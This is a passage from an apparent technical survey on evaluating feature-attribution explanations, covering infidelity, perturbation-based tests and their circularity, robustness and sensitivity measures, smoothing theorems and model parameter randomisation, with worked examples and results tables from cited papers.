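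Yeh and colleagues used the formula to design new attributions. For photographs, they removed random squares, arguing that deleting scattered pixels removes little information when the neighbouring pixels remain. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the attribution optimised for square removal had an infidelity of 2.27 under square removal, compared with 5.78 for Shapley values and between 13.9 and 16.0 for six gradient-based methods. They called this result "as expected", since they had designed the attribution to minimise infidelity under square removal. Under the Shapley perturbations, Shapley values had the lowest infidelity.

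### Two unified accounts of the methods

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reached a similar view by starting from the attribution methods rather than from a test. Their paper, *Explaining by Removing*, describes 26 methods by three choices: how the method removes features, what model behaviour it examines (such as one prediction or the error over a whole dataset), and how it summarises each feature's influence. These choices can be combined independently, and Covert and colleagues tried 80 combinations, 68 of them new.

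Several attribution methods come from the same regression, which fits the model's score on every subset of the features using an intercept plus one number for each feature present. The methods differ in how they weight the subsets. Putting weight only on the full input and on inputs missing one feature gives occlusion. The Shapley weights give Shapley values. Equal weights give Banzhaf values, which average the rise in the score from adding a feature over all subsets of the other features. For the product model, each feature's Banzhaf value is ½. Infidelity with equally likely removals gave ⅔ because it has no intercept to fit, so its fit must match the model's score exactly at the original input.

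The gradient does not fit into this account, because a tiny change removes nothing. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, cover fewer methods, eight, but include four based on gradients. In their account, each method approximates the model near one input with a simple model $g$, usually a linear one:

$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(s, g, x, \xi)$$

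The *neighbourhood* $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution of the random changes $\xi$ to the input $x$, and the *loss* $\ell$ measures how far $g$ is from the model on the changed inputs. Adding a vanishing amount of noise and matching the model's slopes gives the gradient. Scaling the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 and matching slopes gives integrated gradients. Switching features on and off and matching the scores gives LIME, Shapley values or occlusion, depending on how often each on-off pattern occurs. Some popular methods don't fit this framework, including Grad-CAM, which builds heat maps from a late layer of an image network.

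Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Every simple model has a largest error across all inputs, and $d$ now stands for the smallest value of that error that any simple model can achieve. The theorem holds that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d$ in another. This is because every simple model has an error of at least $d$ on some input, and one can build a neighbourhood that contains that input.

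The theorem shows that no explanation is best for all neighbourhoods, but it's weaker than its name suggests. If the model is linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. The neighbourhood where an explanation does badly may also be one that nobody would ask about. Experiments are needed to show whether the neighbourhoods people do use favour different explanations.

Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods by a principle they call model recovery, under which an explanation of a linear model should return the model's weights. On continuous data the gradient does this, while occlusion and integrated gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. The principle seems to favour one kind of question over another. An investor deciding whether to put the next dollar in A or B needs the weights, but one asking where the final capital came from needs the products.

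Two recent reviews extend the bookkeeping. Deng and colleagues sort attribution methods into seven families with a formula for each. For methods based on perturbation it is

$$a_i = \sum_{S} w_S\,\left[F(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - F(x_S)\right]$$

where $a_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, $S$ is a set of other features, $F(x_S)$ is the score with only those features present, and $w_S$ is a weight. In the product model, adding $x_1$ raises the score by 1 if $x_2$ is present and by 0 if it is absent. Occlusion puts all its weight on the first case, and Shapley values weight the two equally.

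Sarpong and Commey list five choices behind an attribution: what a feature's absence means, the reference point, the path between reference and input, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for sharing out a quantity inside the network. They ask researchers to report these choices, and they supply a ten-item checklist for doing so. Deng and colleagues hope that proofs about whole families of methods will establish which ones satisfy accepted principles of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey, by contrast, think that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. The product model supports their view, because each of its two attributions describes something about the model exactly.

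### When a test shares a method's perturbation

From the mathematics, we would expect a method to do well on tests that perturb inputs the same way it does. Experiments support this for infidelity and for other tests.

Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country and explained its predictions for 100 cases. They then altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest, rating a method higher the less the prediction changed. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, Shapley values, occlusion, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did best. They found the same split when they altered the highest-ranked features, and when they used a second dataset, on home-equity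 loans.

Covert and colleagues created the effect on purpose with images of handwritten digits. They computed Shapley values in two ways. One replaced missing pixels with zeros. The other used a *surrogate*, a second model that they had trained to match the original's predictions when some pixels are hidden. They then ran a deletion test on 100 digits, removing pixels in ranked order and recording the model's error, so a higher number is better here:

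| How the test removes pixels | Shapley values with zeros | Shapley values with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.29 | 4.44 |
| Surrogate | 0.47 | 3.15 |
| Another model trained with missing pixels | 0.69 | 3.73 |

Each version does best when the test removes pixels the same way it does. The test in the third row tends to favour the surrogate despite appearing neutral, because, as Covert and colleagues point out, the new model and the surrogate approximate the same thing. Under both zeros and the surrogate, Shapley values also did better than the other ways of summarising a feature's influence. Covert and colleagues say this is because the test uses sets of every size, as the Shapley formula does.

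An additive model removes most of the conflict between tests that share a baseline, but changing the baseline can still change which method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, occlusion, integrated gradients and two other methods score best on a deletion test that replaces features with zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best on one that adds uniform noise. In the investor example, setting A to zero removes 105,000 dollars of final capital, far more than setting B to zero does, but adding the same random sum to each account has a larger effect for B. Picard and colleagues also ran deletion tests of more than 15 methods on a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking again changed with the baseline. Insertion rankings were steadier, but they attribute this to the unrealistic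 images with which an insertion test begins.

The same choices can also make a single method's explanations disagree with each other. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a benchmark of perturbation choices for flood detection in radar images, includes this in the disagreement problem, along with differences between methods.

 

### The charge of circularity

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue from this overlap, in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, that a perturbation test is itself an attribution method. If a tester deletes only the top-ranked word of a sentence and records the fall in the model's score, the AOPC is the same number that occlusion would give that word. Judging attributions by the AOPC therefore measures how closely they resemble another attribution that nobody has shown to be faithful.

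They backed this up with three methods for explaining a classifier of film-review sentences. Leave-one-out is occlusion for words: it deletes each word in turn. Marg averages over the words that a language model considers likely in the same place. HEDGE replaces the rest of the sentence with blank padding and looks at how firmly the remaining words support the prediction. Ju and colleagues kept the AOPC as the measure and varied how they altered the words (higher is better):

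| How the test alters the sentence | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces important words with likely ones | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pads unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method comes first once, though Marg's lead in the second row is small, and HEDGE wins only in the third row, where the tester changes which words to alter as well as how to alter them. Still, a researcher who favoured any of the three methods could have chosen a test that put it first. Ju and colleagues conclude that because we cannot call any one way of altering the input the faithful one, we should not use these tests to compare methods quantitatively.

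Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, start from the same overlap and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They prove that occlusion gets the best possible result on two existing tests, one of which is the rank correlation between the attributions of a text's words and the fall in the model's output when each word is deleted on its own. They ask why anyone who believes that such a test measures explanation quality would use any explanation other than the one that scores best on it.

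Zhou and Shah searched directly for the explanation that scores best on a perturbation test. They measured comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over a whole ranking of the words, and their algorithm built the ranking one word at a time while keeping the 100 most promising partial rankings. On film-review sentences it scored 0.720, against 0.649 for LIME, the best of the existing methods they tried, and 0.578 for Shapley values. They found that their explanations, though tuned to one test, also did well on other tests on average, and were competitive with existing methods where they knew which features mattered. DeepFaith, a later system, trains an explainer on a framework that combines ten measures.

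Zhou and Shah go further and claim a duality in which every test defines a best explanation and every explanation method defines a test on which it scores best. Such a test can simply score explanations by how close they are to the method's own output. Some overlap between methods and tests is therefore unavoidable, which answers the complaint that overlap is improper. But even a useless method has a test on which it scores best, so a good result counts only if there is a reason, apart from the result, to care about that test.

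### Starting from the question

The reason for choosing a particular perturbation can come from what someone wants to know. Han and colleagues hold that it is futile to look for the best explanation before specifying a neighbourhood, and Covert and colleagues advise relying on the evaluations most relevant to the intended use. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the comparisons in a test need to be justified by what the explanation claims and what it is for.

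Suppose the refused applicant asks whether clearing one debt would have changed the decision. The right test removes one debt at a time. Occlusion does best on this test because it computes the answer to that question, and rewarding a correct answer is not circular. Ju and colleagues' results do not undermine this reasoning, but they do count against treating occlusion's success as evidence about another question, such as how to divide the score between the two debts.

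An experiment by Yeh and colleagues fits this reply. They made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model that relied on the image and one that relied on the caption. Sixteen people then looked at explanations and tried to tell which half each model had used. Because the question was about halves, the researchers optimised an attribution for the removal of whole halves. People were right 88% of the time with this attribution, compared with 53% for integrated gradients and 47% for the gradient, where guessing would give about 50%. Each figure is based on only 32 answers, and the experimenters knew in advance where the caption was. But people's success gives some support for the perturbation that does not come from infidelity itself.

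A perturbation with good theoretical support can also be wrong for the question being asked. Covert and colleagues show that the only way of removing a feature that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability is to average the model's output over the values the feature is likely to take, given the features that remain. Under this rule, though, a feature can receive credit even if the model never uses it. If low income tends to go with overdue bills, knowing the applicant's income helps predict the score, so income can receive credit for the refusal. That may be useful to someone checking a lender for hidden bias, but it would be wrong in a notice that must describe the factors "actually considered or scored".

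The reply works only if the tester chooses the question before seeing which method wins, and even then the question may not fully determine the perturbation. Zero is the obvious value for an absent debt, but there is no obvious equivalent for a word. Deleting the word and replacing it with a likely alternative are both ways to estimate what the model would have predicted without it. In Ju and colleagues' experiment, leave-one-out wins when words are deleted and Marg wins when they are replaced.

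## How do sensitivity and robustness relate to faithfulness?

After perturbing an input, a tester can look at the explanation instead of the score, usually to check robustness. If the refused applicant owed one dollar more on a card, for example, the reason for the refusal should presumably stay the same. But a robust explanation can still be wrong, so robustness does not establish faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues also showed, with two cat photographs, that faithfulness does not always require robustness. Still, the two often improve together, and the mathematics gives some idea of when.

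### Four meanings of "sensitivity"

Researchers often use "sensitivity" for the opposite of robustness. They also use it for other properties, and for some of these more is better:

| Name | What it requires or measures | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity axiom | A feature that alone changes the score gets a non-zero attribution | The rule holds |
| Sensitivity-n | Agreement between the attributions of *n* features and the effect of removing them | High |
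| Max-sensitivity | The furthest an explanation moves when the input changes slightly | Low |
| Adversarial sensitivity | How far an explanation moves when a small change to the input flips the prediction | High |

Sundararajan and colleagues' sensitivity axiom has two parts. Under part (a), if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature must have a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient breaks this rule on the flat-topped score that motivated integrated gradients. Under part (b), a feature that has no effect on the model must have zero attribution, as income does in the loan example. Completeness guarantees part (a), because it assigns the whole change in score to the one feature that differs. Neither part involves comparing explanations of nearby inputs.

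Ancona and colleagues introduced Sensitivity-n as a generalisation of completeness. An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of $n$ features, the values it gives those features add up to the drop in the model's score when they are removed. When $n$ covers all the features, this is completeness, and when $n$ is 1, only the occlusion scores satisfy it. For the model that multiplies two features, no attribution satisfies the property at both $n = 1$ and $n = 2$. Since exact agreement is often impossible, they measure the correlation between the sums and the drops, and a high correlation is good.

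Of the sensitivity measures discussed here, only max-sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues, measures a lack of robustness. In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett (2024) want explanations of text classifiers to change when the prediction does, so they look for high adversarial sensitivity. Testers also look for high parameter sensitivity, which they measure by changing the model while keeping the input fixed.

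*What Makes a Good Explanation?* adds a distinction between the explanation's sensitivity and the model's sensitivity, which is how much the model's output changes with the input. Much of the argument about robustness is about how the explanation's sensitivity should relate to the model's.

### Measuring how far an explanation moves

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation that a tester can cause by moving the input a distance of at most $r$:

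$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the attribution at input $x$, and the double bars measure the length of a list of numbers as one would measure a distance on a map. The local Lipschitz measure divides each change in the explanation by the change in the input that caused it:

$$\text{SENS}_{\text{Lip}}(x, r) = \max_{0<\|y-x\|\le r}\ \frac{\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|}{\|y-x\|}$$

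Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the second measure and found that most of the methods then in use were not robust. They limited it to nearby inputs because nobody expects very different inputs to have the same explanation. They also used it only to compare methods, since what counts as a reasonable value depends on the application.

One measure limits the other. Any change in the explanation equals its ratio to the change in the input, multiplied by that change. The ratio is at most $\text{SENS}_{\text{Lip}}$ and the input moves by at most $r$, so

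$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) \le r \cdot \text{SENS}_{\text{Lip}}(x, r)$$

A model whose score is the larger of two features, $s = \max(x_1, x_2)$, illustrates both measures. At the input (1, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), because only $x_1$ affects the score. At (0.99, 1) it is (0, 1). The two inputs are 0.014 apart, but their gradients are 1.41 apart.

The gradient switches where the two features are equal, on a diagonal 0.007 away from (1, 0.99). The largest ratio is therefore about 1.41 divided by 0.007, or 200. With a radius of 0.02, max-sensitivity is 1.41, below the limit of 0.02 × 200 = 4. With a radius of 0.005, both measures are zero because no input within that radius lies across the diagonal. A finding of robustness therefore applies only to the radius used.

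Max-sensitivity sets no such limit on the ratio. At (1, 0.999) the ratio is 2,000, and it grows without bound as the input approaches the diagonal, while max-sensitivity never exceeds 1.41. Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The gradients of these networks jump in the same way. Yeh and colleagues preferred max-sensitivity partly because it stays finite for such networks. They estimate it by trying 50 random nearby inputs, which can miss the one that changes the explanation most.

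Both measures depend on the single worst nearby input, so a few isolated points can decide the result even if the explanation is steady everywhere else. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes an alternative, average sensitivity, which takes the mean change over random nearby inputs. An average is less useful for guarding against deliberate manipulation, because an attacker can look for the worst point. In the survey's medical example, someone alters a scan imperceptibly so that the diagnosis stays the same but the explanation no longer points to the tumour.

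### A steady explanation can be empty

Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation is always optimal for sensitivity, even if it is nonsense. If a lender sent every refused applicant the same attribution, whatever their debts were, the explanation's max-sensitivity and Lipschitz measure would both be zero, the best possible values.

Explanations that do depend on the model can be equally robust and still disagree. For $s = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero, five methods give these attributions:

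| Method | At (1, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1) | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Gradient averaged over nearby inputs | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.07 |
| Occlusion | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 0.014 |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.014 |

The third row shows SmoothGrad, with random noise of up to 0.2 added to each feature. Integrated gradients jump as far as the plain gradient does, because the straight line from zero to the input stays on one side of the diagonal. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients as continuous in the input, which is true for models with smooth gradients but not for this one.

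Occlusion scores and Shapley values change by the same small amount, so they are equally robust. But occlusion makes each feature look unimportant because the other can replace it, while Shapley values give each feature about half the credit. Choosing between them requires asking a question about the model, as it did for the two debts.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more favourable to robustness and argues that an interpretation that satisfies it "should help uncover causally faithful explanations". The paper acknowledges that stability may vary with the criterion of faithfulness, but argues that robust and faithful interpretations from different methods should share some findings. In the max example, occlusion and Shapley values agree only that $x_1$ contributes 0.01 more than $x_2$, and the constant explanation is as robust as either. The argument is more convincing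 for explanations that have already passed some other test of faithfulness.

### A faithful explanation may have to jump

The gradient's jump across the diagonal is correct. At (1, 0.99), raising $x_1$ slightly raises the score, while raising $x_2$ slightly does nothing. At (0.99, 1), the effects are reversed. Any attribution that correctly describes the effect of small changes therefore has to switch from $x_1$ to $x_2$ between those two points, even though the score is 1 at both.

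Manna and Sett point out that Ju and colleagues found experimental evidence of something similar in language models: attributions may change between similar inputs because the model's reasoning has changed. A tester who sees only the attributions cannot tell this apart from an unreliable method. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* similarly objects to requiring a low Lipschitz measure because the limit applies even to small input changes that alter the prediction, when the explanation should change too. The survey recommends maximising robustness only as far as faithfulness allows.

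An explanation that moves much more than the model does can still be a warning sign. Yeh and colleagues prove that it must have a high infidelity at some nearby input, if the perturbations in the infidelity test are large enough. Let $A$ be the most that the predicted fall in the score, $\phi^{\top} I$, can change, averaged over perturbations, when the input moves by up to $r$. Let $B$ and $B'$ be the corresponding changes in the score itself, before and after the perturbation. Then, whenever $A$ is greater than $B + B'$,

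$$\text{worst infidelity within } r \ \ge\ \left(\frac{A - B - B'}{2}\right)^2$$

If the prediction changes a lot between two nearby inputs while the observed fall barely changes, the prediction cannot match the observed fall at both inputs. For the gradient in the max example, with a radius of 0.01 and removal of one feature at a time, $A$ is 0.995 and the other two terms are at most 0.01 each, so the gradient's infidelity must be at least 0.24 somewhere within that radius.

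The result gives no such guarantee for small perturbations. If the tester subtracts only 0.001 from a feature, the predicted fall changes by no more than 0.001, which is less than the score can change within the radius. The lower limit then disappears, as it must, because the gradient exactly predicts the effect of a step that small.

### When smoothing improves faithfulness

Averaging an explanation over nearby inputs makes it steadier but mixes in explanations of other inputs. In the max example, whether this makes the explanation less faithful depends on the perturbation. Removing $x_1$ lowers the score from 1 to 0.99, a fall of 0.01. The gradient predicts a fall of 1, so its squared error is 0.980. Removing $x_2$ has no effect, as the gradient predicts, so the average of the two squared errors is 0.490. The smoothed gradient, taken for simplicity to be (½, ½), predicts falls of 0.5 and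 0.495, for squared errors of 0.240 and 0.245 and an average of 0.243.

The table compares these with an attribution of (0, 0), which gives neither feature any importance. In the third column, the tester removes $x_1$, $x_2$ or both, with equal probability. In the last column, the tester subtracts a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ from one feature.

| Attribution | One feature removed | One or both removed | Tiny step |
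|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (1, 0) | 0.490 | 0.327 | 0 |
| Smoothed (½, ½) | 0.243 | 0.162 | 0.25 ε² |
| Nothing matters (0, 0) | 0.00005 | 0.333 | 0.5 ε² |

Smoothing halves the infidelity under either kind of removal, but for tiny steps the gradient is exact and the smoothed version is wrong. The second column is weaker evidence for smoothing than it looks, because the empty attribution has lower infidelity there than both of the others. When two features can replace each other, removing either one barely changes the output, so any attribution with large values has high infidelity.

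The comparison in that column also depends on scale. In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues multiply each attribution by whatever factor gives it the lowest infidelity. This rescaling shrinks the gradient to (0.01, 0), which predicts both single removals exactly, and smoothing then increases infidelity. When the test also removes both features together, smoothing still gives lower infidelity after rescaling, 0.109 against 0.163.

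Yeh and colleagues prove two theorems about smoothing. The first is that, for any explanation and any model, the max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation is no greater than the average max-sensitivity of the original over the neighbourhood used for smoothing.

The second concerns infidelity and needs conditions. Let $z$ be a random input near $x$, and let $\bar\phi(x)$ be the average of $\phi(z)$ over such inputs. The theorem's limit is

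$$\text{INFD}(\bar\phi, x) \ \le\ \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}\ \mathbb{E}_z\left[\text{INFD}(\phi, z)\right]$$

Smoothing is sure to help if the fraction is below 1 and the average infidelity nearby is close to the infidelity at $x$ itself, which Yeh and colleagues say is usually true. With $\Delta_x(I)$ for the fall in the score when the tester subtracts $I$ from $x$, the two constants are

$$C_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta_z(I) - \Delta_x(I))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(\phi(z)^{\top} I - \Delta_x(I))^2\right]}, \qquad C_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\mathbb{E}_z[\phi(z)^{\top} I - \Delta_x(I)]\right)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(\phi(z)^{\top} I - \Delta_x(I))^2\right]}$$

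and the theorem uses their largest values over all inputs. The denominators are the same: the average squared error when explanations of nearby inputs predict the fall at $x$. $C_1$ is small if the model's response to a perturbation varies little from one nearby input to the next, compared with that error. $C_2$ is small if nearby explanations err in opposite directions, so that averaging cancels their errors. Yeh and colleagues state the condition as $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, but the limit only makes sense when $C_1$ is below 1/4, since otherwise the denominator $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$ is zero or negative.

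The max example meets the theorem's requirements at the input (1, 0.99), with single removals, noise of up to 0.2, and the constants calculated at this input alone. The observed falls vary little nearby, so $C_1$ is about 0.03. The gradient attributes too much to $x_1$ on one side of the diagonal and to $x_2$ on the other, and these errors partly cancel, so $C_2$ is about 0.50. The fraction comes to 0.73 and the average infidelity nearby is 0.376, so the theorem guarantees that the smoothed gradient's infidelity is at most 0.275. Its actual infidelity is 0.243, compared with 0.490 for the plain gradient.

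For tiny steps, the gradient's prediction at each nearby input equals the observed fall there, so the numerator and denominator of $C_1$ become the same and $C_1$ approaches 1. The theorem then no longer applies, and smoothing does harm.

Smoothing helps most when the gradient's jumps are small fluctuations around a steadier trend. Yeh and colleagues construct a model of two features, $a$ and $b$, whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow strips. At (20, 11.9), the score is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that $b$ has no effect. But raising $b$ to 15.9 increases the score to 18. Averaged over a very wide area, the gradient is close to (½, ½), which correctly predicts the increase of 2.

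### Smoothing in experiments

Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on 50 images at a time from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They scaled each attribution to a length of 1 before measuring its sensitivity, so a movement of 1.41 means that the old and new attributions are at right angles. Lower is better in every column:

| Images and method | Max-sensitivity, before → after | Infidelity, before → after |
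|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient × input | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient × input | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, guided backpropagation × input | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

Guided backpropagation is a modified form of the gradient. Yeh and colleagues write that smoothing improved both measures for every method on every dataset, though two of the entries above are ties to two decimal places, and the improvements in infidelity on ImageNet are slight. No entry in their results got worse, so smoothing at this strength did not trade faithfulness for stability.

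Too much smoothing can make an explanation less faithful. As the noise widened from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. An average over a very wide neighbourhood hardly depends on the input at its centre, so the explanation becomes nearly the same for every input.

The same experiments show that the most faithful attribution by this measure need not be the most stable. On ImageNet, the attribution optimised for removing squares had an infidelity of 0.04, far better than any other method's in the comparison, but it also had the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33.

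### Limits for methods that remove features

The gradient jumps in the max example because the slope changes abruptly, although the score itself does not. Methods that remove features use only scores, so a limit on how fast the score can change also limits how fast their attributions can change. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, work out that limit for several methods together. They assume that the score never changes by more than $L$ times the distance the input moves, and that its size never exceeds some number $B$, which is 1 for a probability. Then, for two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

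$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le g \cdot h \cdot \|x - x'\|$$

The factor $g$ depends on how the method removes features, and $h$ on how it turns the resulting scores into attributions. With $d$ features, $h$ is $2\sqrt{d}$ for occlusion, Shapley values and Banzhaf values, and $\sqrt{d}$ for RISE, which averages the score over random subsets that include the feature.

In the max example, $L$ is 1 and $d$ is 2, so occlusion and Shapley values can change by at most 2.83 times the distance between the inputs. For the two inputs 0.014 apart, the limit is 0.04, and both sets of values changed by 0.014. The limit gets looser with more features. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, $h$ is 56.

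For removal with a fixed baseline, $g$ equals $L$. It is larger when the method averages over the likely values of the missing features given the remaining ones, because a small change in the remaining features can then change what the method fills in. Lin and colleagues call the maximum rate of this change $M$, and $g$ becomes $L + 2BM$. For two features with a bell-shaped joint distribution, their formula gives an $M$ of about 0.6 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 5 at a correlation of 0.99. With $L$ and $B$ both equal to 1, $g$ therefore rises from roughly 2 to 11. For some data no finite $M$ exists, so the guarantee does not hold.

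These attributions may therefore become less stable as the replacement values become more realistic. Lin and colleagues assume that the method can compute the likely values exactly, but in practice it can only estimate them.

A plain gradient needs the stronger condition that the slope of the score also changes gradually, which smoothing can provide. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad has a finite Lipschitz constant, which grows with the model's largest gradient, shrinks as the noise increases, and does not depend on the number of features.

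### Does robustness cost faithfulness?

For the gradient, both properties depend on how curved the model is. If $K$ is the most that the slope can change per unit of distance, Yeh and colleagues show that

$$\text{SENS}_{\max} \le K r \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{INFD} \le \frac{K^2}{2}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\|I\|^4\right]$$

If a model has no curvature, its gradient is perfectly steady and perfectly faithful. Less curvature lowers the limits on both how much the gradient can change and how unfaithful it can be, so anyone free to choose the model faces no trade-off between the two.

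One way to get such a model is adversarial training, which trains it on examples altered to fool it. On MNIST, adversarial training reduced the gradient's max-sensitivity from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Part of the drop in infidelity may reflect scale, since infidelity is in squared units of the model's score and a robust model's score changes less. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* reports a more general proof by Tan and Tian (2023) that robust models produce more robust explanations than non-robust ones.

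Retraining doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision the old model made. According to the survey, a trade-off is inevitable in that case if the model itself is very sensitive, because a faithful explanation has to reflect that sensitivity. But Yeh and colleagues conclude that the right amount of smoothing can avoid the trade-off.

The two conclusions are compatible once we specify how large a change the explanation is meant to describe. According to Sarpong and Commey, the real tension is between fidelity at the input and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood. In the max example, the gradient is right about tiny steps but must change abruptly, while the smoothed gradient changes little and better describes a set of removals that includes removing both features. Requiring robustness therefore makes an explanation less faithful to small changes, but may not make it less faithful to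 large ones.

### Rewarding explanations that change

Manna and Sett test the opposite fault, an explanation that stays the same when the model has changed its mind. They take a text $x$, look for a similar text $x'$ that the model classifies differently, and compare the two explanations:

$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

Here $\tau$ is a rank correlation between the two lists of word importances, adapted to texts whose words differ. The distance $d$ is 0 if the ranking stays the same, about 0.5 if the two rankings are unrelated, and 1 if the order reverses. Adversarial sensitivity is the average of $d$ over many pairs. Manna and Sett argue that because the predictions differ, the model's reasoning must differ too, so a faithful explanation should change. They call this a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness.

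They found the pairs in three ways: swapping words for close substitutes, altering characters, and changing details such as names, places and numbers. They kept only altered texts that the model classified with at least 70% confidence. Swapping words was very effective, cutting one model's accuracy on film reviews from 92% to 11%. They then ran six explanation methods on two language models and three datasets. These are some of the results for film reviews with one of the models, BERT, where higher is better in both columns:

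| Method | Comprehensiveness | Adversarial sensitivity, words swapped |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Shapley values | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.66 |

Comprehensiveness and adversarial sensitivity rank the last two methods in opposite orders. The gradient had better comprehensiveness than gradient × input for both models on all three datasets, but gradient × input had higher adversarial sensitivity in all of those cases, under all three kinds of alteration. Manna and Sett take such conflicts as a reason to prefer adversarial sensitivity, since comprehensiveness removes words, which relies on the linearity assumption and can produce nonsensical text.

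Their own test has a weakness similar to the one shown by the constant explanation, because random attributions would give unrelated rankings and score about 0.5, well above the gradient's 0.17. The very high scores may also result from having only two classes. Their probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other equally. If a method gives signed importances for whichever class the model predicted, a flipped prediction reverses every sign and therefore the ranking. The method would then score 1 even if each word affected the model exactly as before. The results are consistent with this, since every method except the gradient scored lower on the one dataset with more than two classes.

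### Which changes each criterion penalises

Max-sensitivity and adversarial sensitivity can conflict over a single pair of inputs. If an altered input within max-sensitivity's radius flips the prediction and the explanation changes too, that change counts against the explanation under max-sensitivity but in its favour under adversarial sensitivity.

Other researchers directly compare changes in the explanation with changes in the model's output. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a test by Wiegreffe and colleagues, called Robustness Equivalence, for models that predict a label and explain it in words. The tester adds increasing amounts of noise to the input and records the noise levels at which the labels start to flip and the explanations start to deteriorate. If the explanations are faithful, the two levels should be similar. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* cites a related condition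 by Dai and colleagues (2021). When the input is changed, for example by switching an applicant's recorded gender, the explanation should change by roughly as much as the model's output. Their formula doesn't specify how to compare a list of attributions with a single score.

The criteria penalise different combinations of change after a small perturbation:

| | Explanation hardly changes | Explanation changes a lot |
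|---|---|---|
| **Model's output hardly changes** | None | Max-sensitivity, local Lipschitz measure, Robustness Equivalence |
| **Model's output changes a lot** | Adversarial sensitivity (if the prediction flips), Robustness Equivalence | Max-sensitivity, local Lipschitz measure |

A constant explanation always falls in the left-hand column, so max-sensitivity can never penalise it. The other two criteria can penalise it only with inputs that change the model's output.

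The gradient in the max example falls in the top right cell, because the score is 1 at both inputs while the attribution switches from one feature to the other. Under all the criteria in that cell, the switch counts as a fault. But the rows of the table record only the output, not the slope, which did change between those inputs. If the question is how the score responds to small changes in the input, the gradient was correct to change.

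## What does changing the model's parameters show about an explanation?

If an attribution stays the same after a tester replaces all of a model's parameters with random numbers, it did not depend on what the model learned, so it cannot be faithful. A large change in the attribution therefore counts in the explanation's favour in this test.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this reasoning into the *model parameter randomisation test* in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, drawn as a picture. The researchers noticed that some of these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model.

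### The test and its first results

The tester computes an attribution map for an image with the trained model, then replaces the parameters of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers. The tester recomputes the map for the same image and measures how similar it is to the original. The tester then randomises the next layer down as well and compares again, continuing until no trained layer is left. In another version, the tester randomises only one layer at a time, keeping the others trained, to see which layers the explanation depends on.

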